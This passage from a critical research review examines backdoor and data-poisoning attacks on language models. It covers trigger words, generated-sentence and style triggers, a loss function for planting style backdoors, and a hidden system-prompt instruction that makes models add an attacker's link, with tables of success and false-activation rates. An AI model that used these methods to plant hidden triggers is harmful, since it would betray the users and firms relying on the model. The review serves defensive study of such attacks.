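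|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend McDonald's | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 52% / 98% / 99% | 55% / 94% / 97% | 61% / 89% / 96% |
| Recommend McDonald's | Mistral 7B | 41% / 99% / 100% | 50% / 96% / 94% | 46% / 93% / 94% |
| Recommend McDonald's | Qwen-2.5 7B | 30% / 92% / 95% | 37% / 76% / 92% | 31% / 82% / 95% |
| Call McDonald's an AI company | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 35% / 100% / 100% | 41% / 100% / 100% | 25% / 95% / 98% |
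| Call McDonald's an AI company | Mistral 7B | 43% / 100% / 100% | 84% / 100% / 100% | 61% / 100% / 100% |
| Call McDonald's an AI company | Qwen-2.5 7B | 69% / 88% / 90% | 13% / 47% / 70% | 13% / 44% / 63% |

With 100 or 200 poisoned pairs, the nonsense word did at least as well as the agent's phrase in every row. On the false statement about AI companies, success on Qwen reached only 63% even with 200 poisoned pairs, below the over 90% claimed in the abstract. With 100 pairs on this task, the paper's table puts the agent's phrase at 43.7%, slightly behind the unrelated phrase (46.9%) and a multi-trigger attack (48.7%), although the paper reports that it beat both.

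The success rates of the fixed-trigger attacks may not measure the effect of the triggers alone. In the paper's examples, most of the poisoned instructions for these attacks also mention fast food or AI companies, so a victim model could have learned to respond to the topic instead of the inserted word.

A clean model's rate matters most when the target is a popular brand. Unpoisoned LLaMA-3.1 already named McDonald's in 33.4% of its answers to triggered prompts, and the rates for four other pairs of phrase and brand ranged from 26% to 36%. With ten poisoned pairs, the victim named McDonald's in 60.7% of its answers. If it kept naming the brand wherever the clean model would have, the poison changed about 41% of the remaining answers:

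$$\frac{60.7-33.4}{100-33.4}\approx 0.41$$

With 200 pairs, the same calculation gives about 94%, so the backdoor was clearly real by then. But if Qwen names McDonald's as often as LLaMA-3.1 does, its 31% with ten poisoned pairs is no evidence of a backdoor. The same caution applies to the 47% that GPT-4o-mini reached with ten pairs, which the researchers uploaded to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With 100 pairs, it reached 98%.

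In a more demanding task, researchers tried to make Qwen2.5 14B write favourable peer reviews whenever a paper contained a certain sentence. When the model had first learned to review from clean examples, the attack succeeded on 8% of papers at a poisoning rate of 10% and on 56% at a rate of 50%. The researchers suspect that a short trigger has less influence in a very long input.

To count successes in the brand tasks, the researchers searched for the brand name and had a GPT model judge unclear outputs. They do not report having people check those judgments, or how often the backdoor activated without its trigger. They did measure the general quality of the victim model's answers, but a model could score well on that and still recommend McDonald's when the trigger is absent.

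### Style triggers and what ordinary users write

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (April 2026) measures false activation directly. Its attack, BadStyle, uses LLaMA-3.1 to rewrite requests in one of six styles. The Bible, Shakespeare and poetry styles are conspicuous, while the informal, legal and "structure" (step-by-step explanation) styles are closer to everyday writing. The attacker wants the victim model to answer a styled request normally but add a sentence with a website link.

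The researchers imagine a company that downloads a tampered model to process support tickets. The attacker sends a ticket written in the chosen style, and the model puts the link in a draft reply or summary. Because the target output is a specific sentence, measuring success depends far less on a judge's opinion than it does when the target is harmful advice.

They fine-tuned the victims on 500 general instructions at a poisoning rate of 20%. Ordinary training gives the added sentence little weight. If it takes up 10 of the 200 word pieces in a response, only 5% of the response's loss concerns the backdoor. The researchers therefore added two terms to the usual loss:

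$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{usual}}-\lambda_f\,\overline{\log P(t_l\mid \hat x,y,t_{<l})}-\lambda_s\,\overline{\log\big(1-P(t_l\mid x,y,t_{<l})\big)}$$

Here t_l is the l-th word piece of the added sentence, y is the normal answer, x̂ is a styled request, and x is a clean one. The bars stand for averages, and the λs are weights. The first new term makes the added sentence more likely after a styled request, and the second makes it less likely after a clean one. An attacker must control training to use these terms, so the results without them better indicate what planted data alone could do.

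The table gives the success rate without the extra terms, then the rate with them. All the triggers, including BGMAttack's paraphrases, which GPT-3.5 wrote this time, were tested on the same victim models.

| Trigger | Mistral 7B | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Phi-4 14B | DeepSeek 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rare word | 99.5% → 100% | 98.5% → 100% | 91.5% → 92% | 95% → 97% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.5% → 100% | 74.5% → 100% | 67% → 85.5% | 85% → 98% |
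| GPT-3.5 paraphrase | 37.5% → 45.5% | 6.5% → 17% | 54% → 54% | 52.5% → 60.5% |
| Bible | 91.5% → 94.5% | 50.5% → 96% | 69% → 96.5% | 92.5% → 93% |
| Poetry | 92% → 96.5% | 10.5% → 73.5% | 87.5% → 97% | 84.5% → 92.5% |
| Shakespeare | 81.5% → 96.5% | 11% → 94% | 74.5% → 96% | 76% → 95% |
| Informal | 59% → 85.5% | 8% → 90.5% | 69% → 73% | 65% → 82.5% |
| Legal | 58% → 99.5% | 2% → 63% | 64% → 99% | 70.5% → 82.5% |
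| Structure | 86.5% → 99.5% | 1.5% → 94% | 64.5% → 90% | 77.5% → 97% |

Without the extra terms, the six styles averaged 60%, the fixed sentence 82% and the fixed word 96%. Much of the gap comes from LLaMA-3.1, on which five of the six styles barely worked. The plain paraphrase averaged 38%, although similar paraphrases had succeeded on nearly all inputs against classifiers trained on thousands of such paraphrases.

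With the extra terms, the styles averaged 91%, but that figure may be too high. For a later test, the researchers repeated the training and testing ten times in what appears to be the same set-up, and the styles averaged only 82%, while the fixed word and the fixed sentence again averaged about 97% and 96%. Informal style on LLaMA-3.1 dropped from 90.5% to 49.3%. Style triggers seem to depend more on chance in training, so a single run is weak evidence of how well they work.

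The researchers then tested the same victim models on customer support tickets, which were not used in training. Each cell below gives the attack success rate followed by the false activation rate, the share of ordinary tickets to which the model responded with the link.

| Trigger | Mistral 7B | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Phi-4 14B | DeepSeek 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rare word | 100% / 2% | 100% / 1% | 86.5% / 2% | 98.5% / 6.5% |
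| Fixed sentence | 99% / 0% | 99.5% / 36.5% | 89.5% / 2% | 96.5% / 17.5% |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrase | 92.5% / 73.5% | 54.5% / 15% | 95% / 86.5% | 98.5% / 97.5% |
| Bible | 100% / 1% | 100% / 2.5% | 97% / 1.5% | 99% / 1.5% |
| Informal | 92% / 3% | 90.5% / 9.5% | 81.5% / 9.5% | 87% / 2% |
| Legal | 88% / 11% | 90% / 73.5% | 97.5% / 13% | 94.5% / 16.5% |
| Structure | 100% / 3.5% | 97.5% / 2.5% | 86.5% / 10.5% | 95% / 36.5% |

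The paraphrase has high success rates but also high false activation. DeepSeek added the link to 98.5% of the paraphrased tickets and to 97.5% of the ordinary ones, so it had hardly learned to tell them apart. On the general instructions, its false activation rate had been 11.5%. One likely reason for the increase is that support tickets are already polite and tidy, much like GPT-3.5's prose. Legal style on LLaMA-3.1 has a similar problem, perhaps because many customers write formally when they complain.

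Theory predicts this effect when innocent text resembles the trigger. Biblical English rarely activates the backdoor by accident, but the less conspicuous everyday styles do so more often. The main exception among them is informal style on DeepSeek.

Resemblance to the trigger can't explain every false activation. The fixed sentence is a remark about a 3D film, which customers are unlikely to put in a ticket, yet LLaMA-3.1 added the link to 36.5% of the ordinary tickets. On the general instructions, adding the two loss terms raised this model's false activation rate from 1.5% to 19.5%. The training method may have made the model too prone to adding the link, even though one of the new terms was meant to prevent false activations.

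BadStyle also has a version that requires no training. The attacker hides an instruction about the style in the system prompt, the text a provider places before every conversation. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is not a backdoor in the strict sense. On GPT-4, the Bible style, the fixed word and the fixed sentence each succeeded on 90% of tickets with no false activations, while the informal style reached 59.5%. No trigger exceeded 41% on Phi-4, possibly because the model was worse at recognising a style or following the hidden instruction.

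### Whether larger training sets need more poison

None of these three studies' main comparisons adds clean data while keeping the number of poisoned samples fixed, so their results don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters. Souly and colleagues ran this comparison for a fixed trigger. Besides training models from scratch, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger phrase. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned samples, and they found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Together with their finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, this suggests that a larger training set offers little protection against a fixed trigger. The result may not apply to generated triggers, since further clean training weakened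 BGMAttack's paraphrases far more than the fixed sentence. More clean data would also include more formal complaints and polished prose with normal responses. These are counter-examples to a legal-style or paraphrase trigger, so the number of poisoned samples needed might grow with the dataset. Souly and colleagues also left open whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant.

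## Control experiments on what the victim learns

A high attack success rate shows that the victim model learned to respond to some feature of the poisoned texts, but not which one. The model could be reacting to the generated sentence's wording, topic or position, or to the length it adds to the text. Control experiments change one of these features while keeping the others the same, and test whether the backdoor still fires.

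### Testing one keyword at a time

In TrojanLM, the attacker chooses the trigger keywords, so Zhang and colleagues could test whether the victim had learned the intended rule. As described earlier, victims trained to require two keywords often reacted to just one until their training data included counter-examples. The table adds the other settings, including text completion, and gives the share of one-keyword inputs on which the victim behaved normally. The first figure in each cell is for partial fine-tuning, which trains only the newly added parts of the system, and the second is for full fine-tuning.

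| Task and victim | Keywords | Without counter-examples | With counter-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | Noun and verb | 57% / 64% | 94% / 95% |
| Toxic comments, BERT | Noun and adjective | 56% / 67% | 94% / 96% |
| Toxic comments, XLNet | Noun and verb | 20% / 27% | 98% / 98% |
| Toxic comments, XLNet | Noun and adjective | 23% / 36% | 99% / 99% |
| Text completion, GPT-2 | Noun and verb | 44.8% / 78.5% | 91.1% / 98.8% |
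| Text completion, GPT-2 | Noun and adjective | 34.3% / 79.9% | 96.0% / 98.9% |

Victim models strongly tend to treat each keyword as separate evidence. Zhang and colleagues also tested a harder rule, training BERT to react when a comment contained either of two keywords but not both. Without counter-examples, BERT correctly handled only 10% to 17% of comments containing both keywords when the backdoor made harmless comments look toxic, and 1% when it made toxic comments look harmless. Counter-examples raised the first figure to at least 98%, but the second only to about 45%, so the backdoor still fired on more than half of those comments.

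The usual explanation of the one-keyword results is that each word triggers the backdoor by itself, but the victim could also have learned to react partly to the generator's phrasing. The one-keyword inputs apparently contained generated sentences too, and without counter-examples, every generated sentence in the training data came with the attacker's output. Testing generated sentences with neither keyword and human sentences with one keyword would separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report neither test.

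Counter-examples make the phrasing much less useful as a signal. With them, the two-keyword attack on BERT still succeeded on about 95% or more of triggered comments after partial fine-tuning, so the keywords were a strong enough signal on their own. This conclusion doesn't apply to Li and colleagues' attacks, which have no keywords.

### Changing the topic

Li and colleagues wanted to show that the victim responds to a generator's style rather than the topic of its sentences. They poisoned the training texts with PPLM sentences on seven topics and tested the backdoor with sentences on two others. The success rate for toxic comments was still 97%, so topic can't explain most of the backdoor's success.

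However, the test was less demanding than it seems, because the steering was weak. The paper prints five comments with PPLM triggers, and none of the triggers is recognisably about any of the nine topics. Three contain "I'm not", as in "I'm not sure" or "I'm not going to". If the other triggers were similar, the victim could learn little about topic from them and saw the same conversational phrases in training and testing.

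The way the sentences end also did not change. The three triggers with "I'm not" all break off mid-sentence, probably because PPLM stopped at its length limit. A translation example breaks off in a place name. A classifier could learn to associate unfinished endings with the attacker's label, whatever the topic, without learning anything subtle about GPT-2's prose.

Li and colleagues also looked at whether the triggers work by adding harmless words. They point out that the victim labels some comments harmless even though the generated sentences contain insults themselves. Even a clean model might call a comment harmless if half of the insult is gone, but that doesn't explain the label on a comment that still contains an insult followed by another one. However, the researchers chose only a few examples, which can't show how much of the 97% a clean model would also have labeled harmless.

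### Replacing the generator with human sentences

The best control in the paper replaces generated triggers with human-written ones. Li and colleagues took sentences from the 9,571 comments that had trained their LSTM generator. They removed these comments from the victim's data, then appended a randomly drawn sentence to each poisoned comment. In a second version, they limited the pool to 100 sentences.

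| Source of the trigger sentence | Do whole sentences recur? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of 9,571 human sentences | Hardly ever | 38% |
| Pool of 100 human sentences | Yes | 98% in the text, 99% in the table |
| LSTM | No | 99% |

All three attacks used 292 poisoned comments, and each attack adds or substitutes a sentence. The low figure in the first row therefore suggests that an extra sentence alone is a weak trigger. The researchers also conclude that the victim can't be relying on length, because human sentences make a comment longer too.

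The difference between the two pools probably comes from memorisation. With 292 random draws from 100 sentences, each sentence appears about three times on average, and about 95% of the pool appears at least once:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^{292}\approx 0.95$$

If the test triggers come from the same pool, the victim has already seen nearly all of them with the target label. With a pool of 9,571 sentences, it has seen only 3% of them. It would then have to find a feature the sentences share, and random human sentences share little except that they were added.

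By the same reasoning, the LSTM's 99% can't come from the victim remembering whole sentences, since each trigger was new, but it could come from recurring phrases. Two of the paper's four LSTM examples open with the same odd phrase, "You get your way up to", and three contain some form of "I am gonna" or "I am not gonna". The LSTM was built from the same comments as the human pool, but beam search favours their most probable phrases. It may therefore reduce thousands of varied comments to a small stock of phrases, which the victim could learn almost as easily as it learns 100 fixed sentences.

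Li and colleagues measured repetition as the share of word sequences in each collection that were unique. This share was generally higher for human sentences than for generated ones, which they take as a reason why the generated sentences work as triggers. In the toxic-comment data, though, it was higher for the generated sentences than for the original comments. The comparison is hard to interpret because the share usually falls as a collection grows, and the collections may have differed in size. Generated sentences could also work as triggers without being more repetitive overall, because a few phrases that are common in them and rare elsewhere would be enough.

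The two sets of experiments also differ in ways that could affect the gap between 38% and 99%. The human sentences were appended, whereas the generated ones may have replaced half of each comment. The victim scored above 98% on clean comments in the pool experiment, but a clean model reached only 94.8% in the main one, which suggests that the pool experiment used different training data, perhaps the much larger unbalanced collection. If so, 292 poisoned comments would have been a far smaller share than the stated 1%. The pool of 100 went through the same procedure and still reached 98%, so the setup can't have prevented the backdoor from working, but it could have made a weaker signal harder to learn.

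The 38% also lacks a clean-model baseline. About nine in ten comments in the original collection are harmless, so most pool sentences are too. Attaching a harmless sentence to a short insult may lead even a clean model to classify the result as harmless. If a clean model did this 10% of the time, the backdoor would account for at most 28 of the 38 points, and at 35% it would account for at most 3.

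### Position, and a planted sentence

Generated continuations always come at the end of the text in these attacks, so the victim may learn to react to something unusual there. Li and colleagues tested the effect of position only in their other attack, which replaces letters with lookalike characters. A translation model that had learned the trigger at the start of a sentence reacted to three replaced characters there 99.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they were at random positions and 5.7% when they were at the end. Each test used the same kind of characters, so the victim must have learned their position too.

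In the translation experiment, a victim could also learn to produce the attacker's sentence whenever a short second sentence follows the first. Translation datasets usually pair one sentence with its translation, but the triggered input in the paper's example is one sentence followed by the beginning of a second. The French output has the attacker's sentence in place of a translation of the second. Li and colleagues ran the human-sentence control only on toxic comments, so it doesn't rule this out for translation.

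Question answering raises a more serious problem. The planted proverb about apples appears in every poisoned example but, as the paper describes the data, in no clean ones. The victim could learn to answer "apple" whenever the paragraph contains the proverb and ignore the question. Normal performance on clean paragraphs would not reveal this, because they don't contain the proverb.

Some evidence suggests that the question mattered. The LSTM's questions worked better than PPLM's, even with far fewer poisoned examples. If the victim relied only on the proverb, the choice of generator should have made no difference, apart from chance. But the paper doesn't report the decisive test, which would pair an ordinary human question with a paragraph containing the proverb. The near-perfect success rates in question answering are therefore weak evidence that BERT learned to recognise generated questions.

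### Decoding methods

Li and colleagues suspected that clumsier sentences make stronger triggers. The results described earlier fit this idea for toxic comments but not for translation, and the evidence from toxic comments is weak. Greedy decoding did best of the six beam widths they tried, but they describe the effect of beam width as small. The validation set has only about 1,600 toxic comments, so if they tested on all of them, half a percentage point is eight comments.

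A wider beam makes each trigger sentence more fluent, as measured by its probability under the LSTM, but it may also make the sentences more alike, which could strengthen the trigger. Greedy decoding and beam search are both deterministic, so the same prefix always leads to the same sentence, and similar prefixes often lead to similar ones. To separate the effect of fluency from that of similarity, researchers would have to change fluency while holding the variety of phrases constant, or the reverse.

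### Traces that a generator can leave

Research on detecting machine-written text helps show what a victim model could learn. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) compared ways of choosing words from GPT-2's probabilities. Methods that exclude unlikely words prevent the strange choices that readers notice. They found that these methods make the text more convincing to people but leave statistical irregularities that classifiers can detect.

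A simple calculation shows why excluding words leaves a trace. Suppose that nucleus decoding removes the least likely words at each step, and that people choose one of the removed words 5% of the time. A generated text never contains such a choice. If the choices are independent, the probability that a human text of n words contains none either is

$$0.95^{\,n}$$

This probability is 36% for 20 words and 0.6% for 100. A classifier that could recognise the removed words would flag every generated text of 100 words and fewer than 1% of human texts of that length. A text can therefore be recognisable by the words it lacks, even if it contains nothing odd. Real victims don't have access to the generator's probabilities, so they can only approximate this test, for instance by learning that unusual words are missing.

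The irregularity in generated text depends on the decoding method as well as the model. Ippolito and colleagues found that a detector trained on text from one decoding method could do much worse on text from another. A victim model might likewise recognize triggers less reliably if an attacker kept the same generator but changed its decoding settings.

More recent models also have recognisable vocabularies. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Much of the difference between the chatbots came from how often each used particular words. The differences persisted even after another language model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text.

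These results make it more plausible that BGMAttack's trigger is the generator's pattern of word probabilities, as *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* claims. But the paper doesn't isolate this pattern, and its examples contain much cruder signals. For example, ChatGPT replaces "food" with "gastronomy" and rewrites "now it's just tired", from a film review, as a remark about being "fatigued".

BART, the summarising model, often changes the subject completely. It turns one negative film review into a report about a state of emergency, attributed to CNN, and a restaurant review into a few lines about wanting a cup of coffee. A victim model could identify many such texts by their subject alone. They also have little or no sentiment left, so there may be no correct label to judge the victim's output against.

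Translation errors are another possible signal. The translation model mBART turned "sterling silver" into "British lean meat" in a product review. A table in the paper's appendix compares paraphrases made by translating texts into German or Chinese and back. It gives the attack success rate, followed by the BLEU score in brackets. BLEU appears to measure how closely the paraphrase matches the original wording, with higher scores meaning a closer match.

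| Dataset | Google Translate, German | Google Translate, Chinese | mBART, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69.0% (29.9) | 84.5% (14.9) | 80.5% (17.6) |
| AG News | 88.3% (22.7) | 95.1% (14.7) | 92.9% (19.6) |
| Amazon | 92.8% (35.9) | 98.4% (25.0) | 97.1% (18.6) |
| Yelp | 95.5% (32.5) | 98.7% (24.3) | 97.2% (13.4) |
| IMDB | 97.2% (33.9) | 98.8% (28.2) | 98.8% (7.8) |

Translation through German always preserves the original wording best and gives the weakest backdoor. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* attributes this to Chinese being further from English than German is, which makes translation through Chinese harder and changes the text more. This fits the theoretical limit, since a rewriting that changes less leaves triggered and clean texts more alike.

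The amount of change to the text doesn't fully explain the strength of the backdoor, though. On Yelp and Amazon, mBART changes the text more than Google Translate does through Chinese, but its backdoor is slightly weaker. Success rates in these cases are above 97%, which leaves little room for a difference. The paper also doesn't test a clean model on the translations, so some of the apparent successes may be reviews that lost their sentiment when translated into Chinese and back.

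### Formatting, content and style

The difference in capitalization between SST-2 and chatbot text could also have acted as a trigger in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*. The paper doesn't specify whether it used the version of BERT that distinguishes capitals or the one that lowercases everything. The 90.2% success rate on SST-2 suggests the lowercase version, because a victim that could see capitals should have learned such an obvious signal almost perfectly at a poisoning rate of about 15%.

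*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* removes this cue. Its attack also reverses the content between training and testing, from positive to negative in film reviews and from harmless to toxic in abuse detection. The victim therefore can't succeed on the test texts by recognising the kind of content that came with the poison. Only the requested style and the model that writes it stay the same.

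The results with and without a requested style suggest that the style matters far more in film reviews than in news. They don't show whether the victim learned biblical prose in general or GPT-3.5's imitation of it. A victim that learned the general style should also react to a biblical review written by a person, but one that learned the openings GPT-3.5 uses most often might not. The paper also generated biblical texts with an older style-transfer model, so it could have partly tested this by training a victim on one model's texts and testing it on the other's. Instead, it trained and tested each victim on texts from the same model.

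### Testing with a different generator

A swapped-generator test poisons the victim with text from one language model, then uses another to write the test-time triggers. The backdoor should fail if it depends on traces specific to the first model, but still work if it depends on something that machine-written texts share or on the act of rewriting.

*ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* reports no such test, although it has paraphrases of the same five datasets from ChatGPT, BART, mBART and Google Translate. Testing a victim trained on each generator's paraphrases with triggers from all four would require no new text. The paper shows only that each generator works when the attacker uses it both to poison the training data and to trigger the backdoor.

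The main experiments in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* don't include a swap either. The paper compares two versions of GPT-3.5 as attack tools and finds that they behave similarly, with the chat version more effective on average. That similarity doesn't show whether either version can activate backdoors created with the other.

Experiments with natural style triggers on instruction-tuned models provide some indirect evidence. The DeepSeek victim poisoned with GPT-3.5 paraphrases reacted to nearly every ordinary support ticket, although nobody had paraphrased those tickets with GPT-3.5 for the attack. The victim must therefore have learned something much broader than GPT-3.5's word choices.

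If text from any fluent language model can activate the backdoor, the attacker does not depend on one provider, but people who polish their reviews with an unrelated chatbot will also set it off.

### How to isolate the generator's traces

None of these papers combines the controls needed to show that a victim has learned the artefacts of one particular generator. Researchers could test this on the toxic-comment task by poisoning a victim with continuations from generator A. They would then test it on one set of toxic comments, each ending in turn with a new continuation from A, a continuation from generator B, and a continuation written by a person.

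The sentences would all need to be complete and have the same formatting and range of lengths. They should follow the full comment without replacing any of it. Both generators should receive the same instructions, because otherwise a difference between A and B might come from the instructions rather than the models.

A clean model would have to classify every version as well. For each type of ending c, the effect of the backdoor is

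$$E(c)=R_{\text{poisoned}}(c)-R_{\text{clean}}(c)$$

where R is the share of comments that a model calls harmless. Suppose the clean model does so for 10% of the comments in all three groups, and the poisoned model for 95% with sentences from A, 70% with sentences from B and 30% with human sentences. The effects are then 85, 60 and 20 points. About 20 points would come with any added sentence, another 40 with machine-written text, and the remaining 25 with generator A in particular. In real data, the contributions may not add up so neatly, but the comparison would at least distinguish a trace of one model from a reaction to generated text in general.

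A second version would add correctly labelled comments that end in human-written sentences or sentences from B to the poisoned training data. Like the counter-examples in TrojanLM, these comments would keep the victim from reducing its training error by reacting to every added or machine-written sentence. If sentences from A still activate the backdoor and the others don't, the victim has learned something specific to A. If the attack fails, the earlier success probably depended on a feature that the endings share, although A's traces might also be too faint to learn from that amount of poison.

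Further tests could narrow down the trace. If the backdoor still fires after the words in A's test sentences are shuffled, it must rely largely on which words A uses. Changing only A's decoding method would show whether the victim had learned how the attacker sampled the text. Removing the most common phrases from A's sentences would test whether the "input-specific" triggers work through a few recurring phrases.

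Each condition would need several training runs. With 1,600 test comments, sampling error is only about one percentage point, but results for style triggers in instruction-tuned models varied far more than that when researchers repeated the training. With only one run per condition, a 25-point difference between A and B could come from the random order of the training data.

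## Human ratings and text statistics

Zhang and colleagues tested TrojanLM's text in three studies with paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Much of the other evidence on stealth consists of automatic scores such as perplexity.

### Ratings of single sentences

In the first study, 70 workers rated sentences from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how well each fitted a neighbouring sentence. Zhang and colleagues drew 20 pairs of adjacent sentences from web articles, leaving out overly long and low-quality ones. One sentence of each pair was the context, and the other appeared in four versions. The natural version was the real sentence. For the perturbed version, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted or flipped words in the real sentence two to four times. GPT-2 wrote the third version from the context alone, and TrojanLM's generator wrote the fourth from the context and two to four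 keywords. At least 20 workers rated each sentence without knowing its source.

The table gives the average ratings, with their spread (apparently the standard deviation) in brackets.

| Version | Fluency | Fit to context |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3.77 (1.18) | 2.98 (1.46) |
| GPT-2 | 3.67 (1.30) | 3.29 (1.44) |
| TrojanLM's generator | 3.84 (1.18) | 3.54 (1.36) |
| Perturbed | 2.81 (1.29) | not rated |

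The workers clearly noticed the damage in the perturbed sentences, which scored about a point lower than the others. The generator's lead of 0.07 over natural text is too small to mean anything. If each version received n independent ratings with spreads s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{1.18^2+1.18^2}{400}}\approx 0.08$$

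so the lead is less than one standard error.

The generator's lead over natural text is larger for fit, at 0.56 points in the paper's table (its text gives 0.44). With 400 independent ratings, the standard error would be 0.10, but the ratings cover only 20 sentences per version. If the workers largely agreed about each sentence, the effective sample size is closer to 20 and the standard error closer to 0.45, so another 20 pairs might have given a quite different result.

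The real sentences' score of only 2.98 for fit is also strange. A writer often moves to a new point in the next sentence, while a generator that has just read the context tends to stay on its topic. The workers may have rewarded sentences for repeating the topic, which doesn't necessarily make them inconspicuous in an article.

The main weakness of the study is its choice of keywords. Zhang and colleagues took them from the real neighbouring sentence, so they already suited the context. In the attack, the same keywords have to go into every text, whatever it is about. The pairs include "clear" and "potato", "frozen" and "forest", "cut" and "wool", and "risky" and "wind". Such pairs produced the potato in the football uniform and the frozen light over the forest, but the workers rated no sentences of that kind. Their scores therefore measure how well the generator writes with easy keywords,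 and the real triggers would probably score lower, at least for fit.

The study also didn't compare generated sentences with a fixed trigger sentence. Its perturbed sentences resemble those from the random-insertion attack but are more heavily damaged, since that attack adds only one or two words and deletes nothing. A fixed sentence such as Dai and Chen's would probably score well on fluency. The workers who rated fluency couldn't have noticed its poor fit to some texts, because they saw each sentence without its context. The study therefore gives good evidence that generated sentences read better than damaged ones, but it doesn't show that they are less noticeable than a fixed sentence.

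### Triggers that change the right answer

The second study did use trigger sentences from the attack. Eighty workers saw comments with their original labels or question-answering paragraphs with their original answers. Each text had one passage underlined, and workers judged whether the label or answer was right with that passage and without it. The underlined passage was the trigger sentence in 40 comments and 20 paragraphs. Another 20 comments and 20 paragraphs had no trigger and were used to check the quality of the workers' judgments.

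The trigger sentence changed the outcome in 16% of cases for toxic comments and 21% for question answering, although the paper describes both rates as below 20%.

These changes affect how to count successful attacks. Suppose an inserted sentence really does make a harmless comment offensive. The label "toxic" is then correct, but the attack success rate still counts it as a success. Let a be the measured success rate and h the share of inputs whose right answer changed. In the worst case, all the changed inputs are among the successes, and the success rate on the remaining inputs is

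$$\frac{a-h}{1-h}$$

With a noun and a verb as keywords, TrojanLM made BERT label 94.8% of harmless comments as toxic. The correction hardly changes this rate, which in the worst case falls to 93.8% with h = 16%. In question answering with a single noun, the correction lowers the rate from 83.0% to 78.5%. Weaker attacks lose more. With h = 16%, a measured rate of 50% could be as low as 40% after correction.

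The worst case is unlikely, and h is uncertain. Workers may change their minds or answer carelessly regardless of which sentence is added. The items without triggers could have provided a baseline for this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report those results. In question answering, the workers judged only whether the original answer was still right, so a changed judgment doesn't mean they would have taken their answer from the trigger sentence, as the attacker wants.

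The study can't show whether people notice the triggers, because the underlining pointed them out.

The third study concerned text completion, where the victim model's own output might look suspicious. Fifty-five workers judged 40 passages, half of them written after triggered prompts. They called 93% of the passages in the toxic group toxic, and 2% of those in the non-toxic group. If the groups follow the verdicts of the toxicity detector that measured success in the main experiments, that detector agrees well with people. The success rate of 73.7% for a single noun after full fine-tuning would then be about 69% by human judgment:

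$$0.93\times 73.7\%+0.02\times 26.3\%\approx 69\%$$

The workers also gave the non-toxic passages an average quality rating of 3.22, compared with 3.47 for natural web text. There is no such rating for the toxic passages, although these are what a reader would see after the backdoor is triggered.

### Checking labels with students

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* used human ratings to check whether people agreed with the texts' labels, as a clean-label attack requires. Five computer science graduate students each marked the same 600 texts as positive or negative, and their majority vote served as the human label. The texts were original SST-2 sentences, GPT-3.5's rewrites in biblical and tweet style, rewrites in the same styles by an older style-transfer model, and rewrites by the syntactic attack.

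GPT-3.5's texts had the fewest wrong labels of the three attacks, and the tweet style was more reliable than the biblical one. This partly addresses the concern that GPT-3.5 might fail to write a negative review when asked for one. The students judged only sentiment, so their ratings don't show whether the reviews look natural.

The researchers first tried the same task on Mechanical Turk, but workers there barely did better than chance, even on the original SST-2 sentences. Since TrojanLM's studies used the same website, some of the 16% and 21% may be careless answers. The fluency ratings seem less affected, because careless workers would not have rated the perturbed sentences a whole point lower.

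### Claims of stealth without readers

Li and colleagues claim that human inspectors would miss their trigger sentences because well-trained language models write them. But they report no human study of these sentences, only their length, perplexity and share of unique phrases, which are poor evidence of whether a reader would notice them.

The newer *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* calls its style triggers "imperceptible". But in its Bible-style example, a routine question about databases contains the words "betwixt" and "fashioned". The legal version of the same question is stiff but could pass in a formal email. The Bible style goes against the paper's own advice that attackers choose a style without obvious features or rare usages.

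The three "human cognition assessments" mentioned in the abstract of *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* are all automatic scores. The researchers also compared a few poisoned samples by eye, and they acknowledge in their limitations section that independent human evaluation is still needed.

### Scores for ChatGPT's paraphrases

Each cell below gives the three scores in this order: perplexity under GPT-2, the number of errors found by a grammar checker, and similarity in meaning to the original. The paper calls the last one BERTScore but describes computing it with SBERT, a model that turns texts into vectors that a program can compare. Clean text has no similarity score because there is nothing to compare it with.

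| Dataset | Clean text | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Syntactic trigger | Back-translation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 234.9 / 3.8 | 485.7 / 4.5 / 0.92 | 241.5 / 3.8 / 0.83 | 259.8 / 3.0 / 0.63 | 322.5 / 0.5 / 0.75 | 76.6 / 0.2 / 0.65 |
| AG News | 107.1 / 5.9 | 192.0 / 8.2 / 0.91 | 158.5 / 6.0 / 0.89 | 235.4 / 5.0 / 0.64 | 149.7 / 1.1 / 0.84 | 32.7 / 0.6 / 0.82 |
| Amazon | 43.4 / 3.3 | 74.8 / 12.4 / 0.95 | 62.8 / 10.2 / 0.94 | 91.8 / 3.8 / 0.78 | 82.9 / 2.8 / 0.84 | 30.0 / 0.7 / 0.80 |
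| Yelp | 46.6 / 6.6 | 129.6 / 22.0 / 0.94 | 57.5 / 18.4 / 0.95 | 86.6 / 5.3 / 0.77 | 86.6 / 5.3 / 0.84 | 25.0 / 1.2 / 0.80 |
| IMDB | 30.2 / 10.0 | 44.4 / 31.1 / 0.96 | 37.1 / 27.4 / 0.98 | 64.5 / 9.8 / 0.77 | 65.9 / 9.9 / 0.86 | 23.9 / 3.1 / 0.82 |

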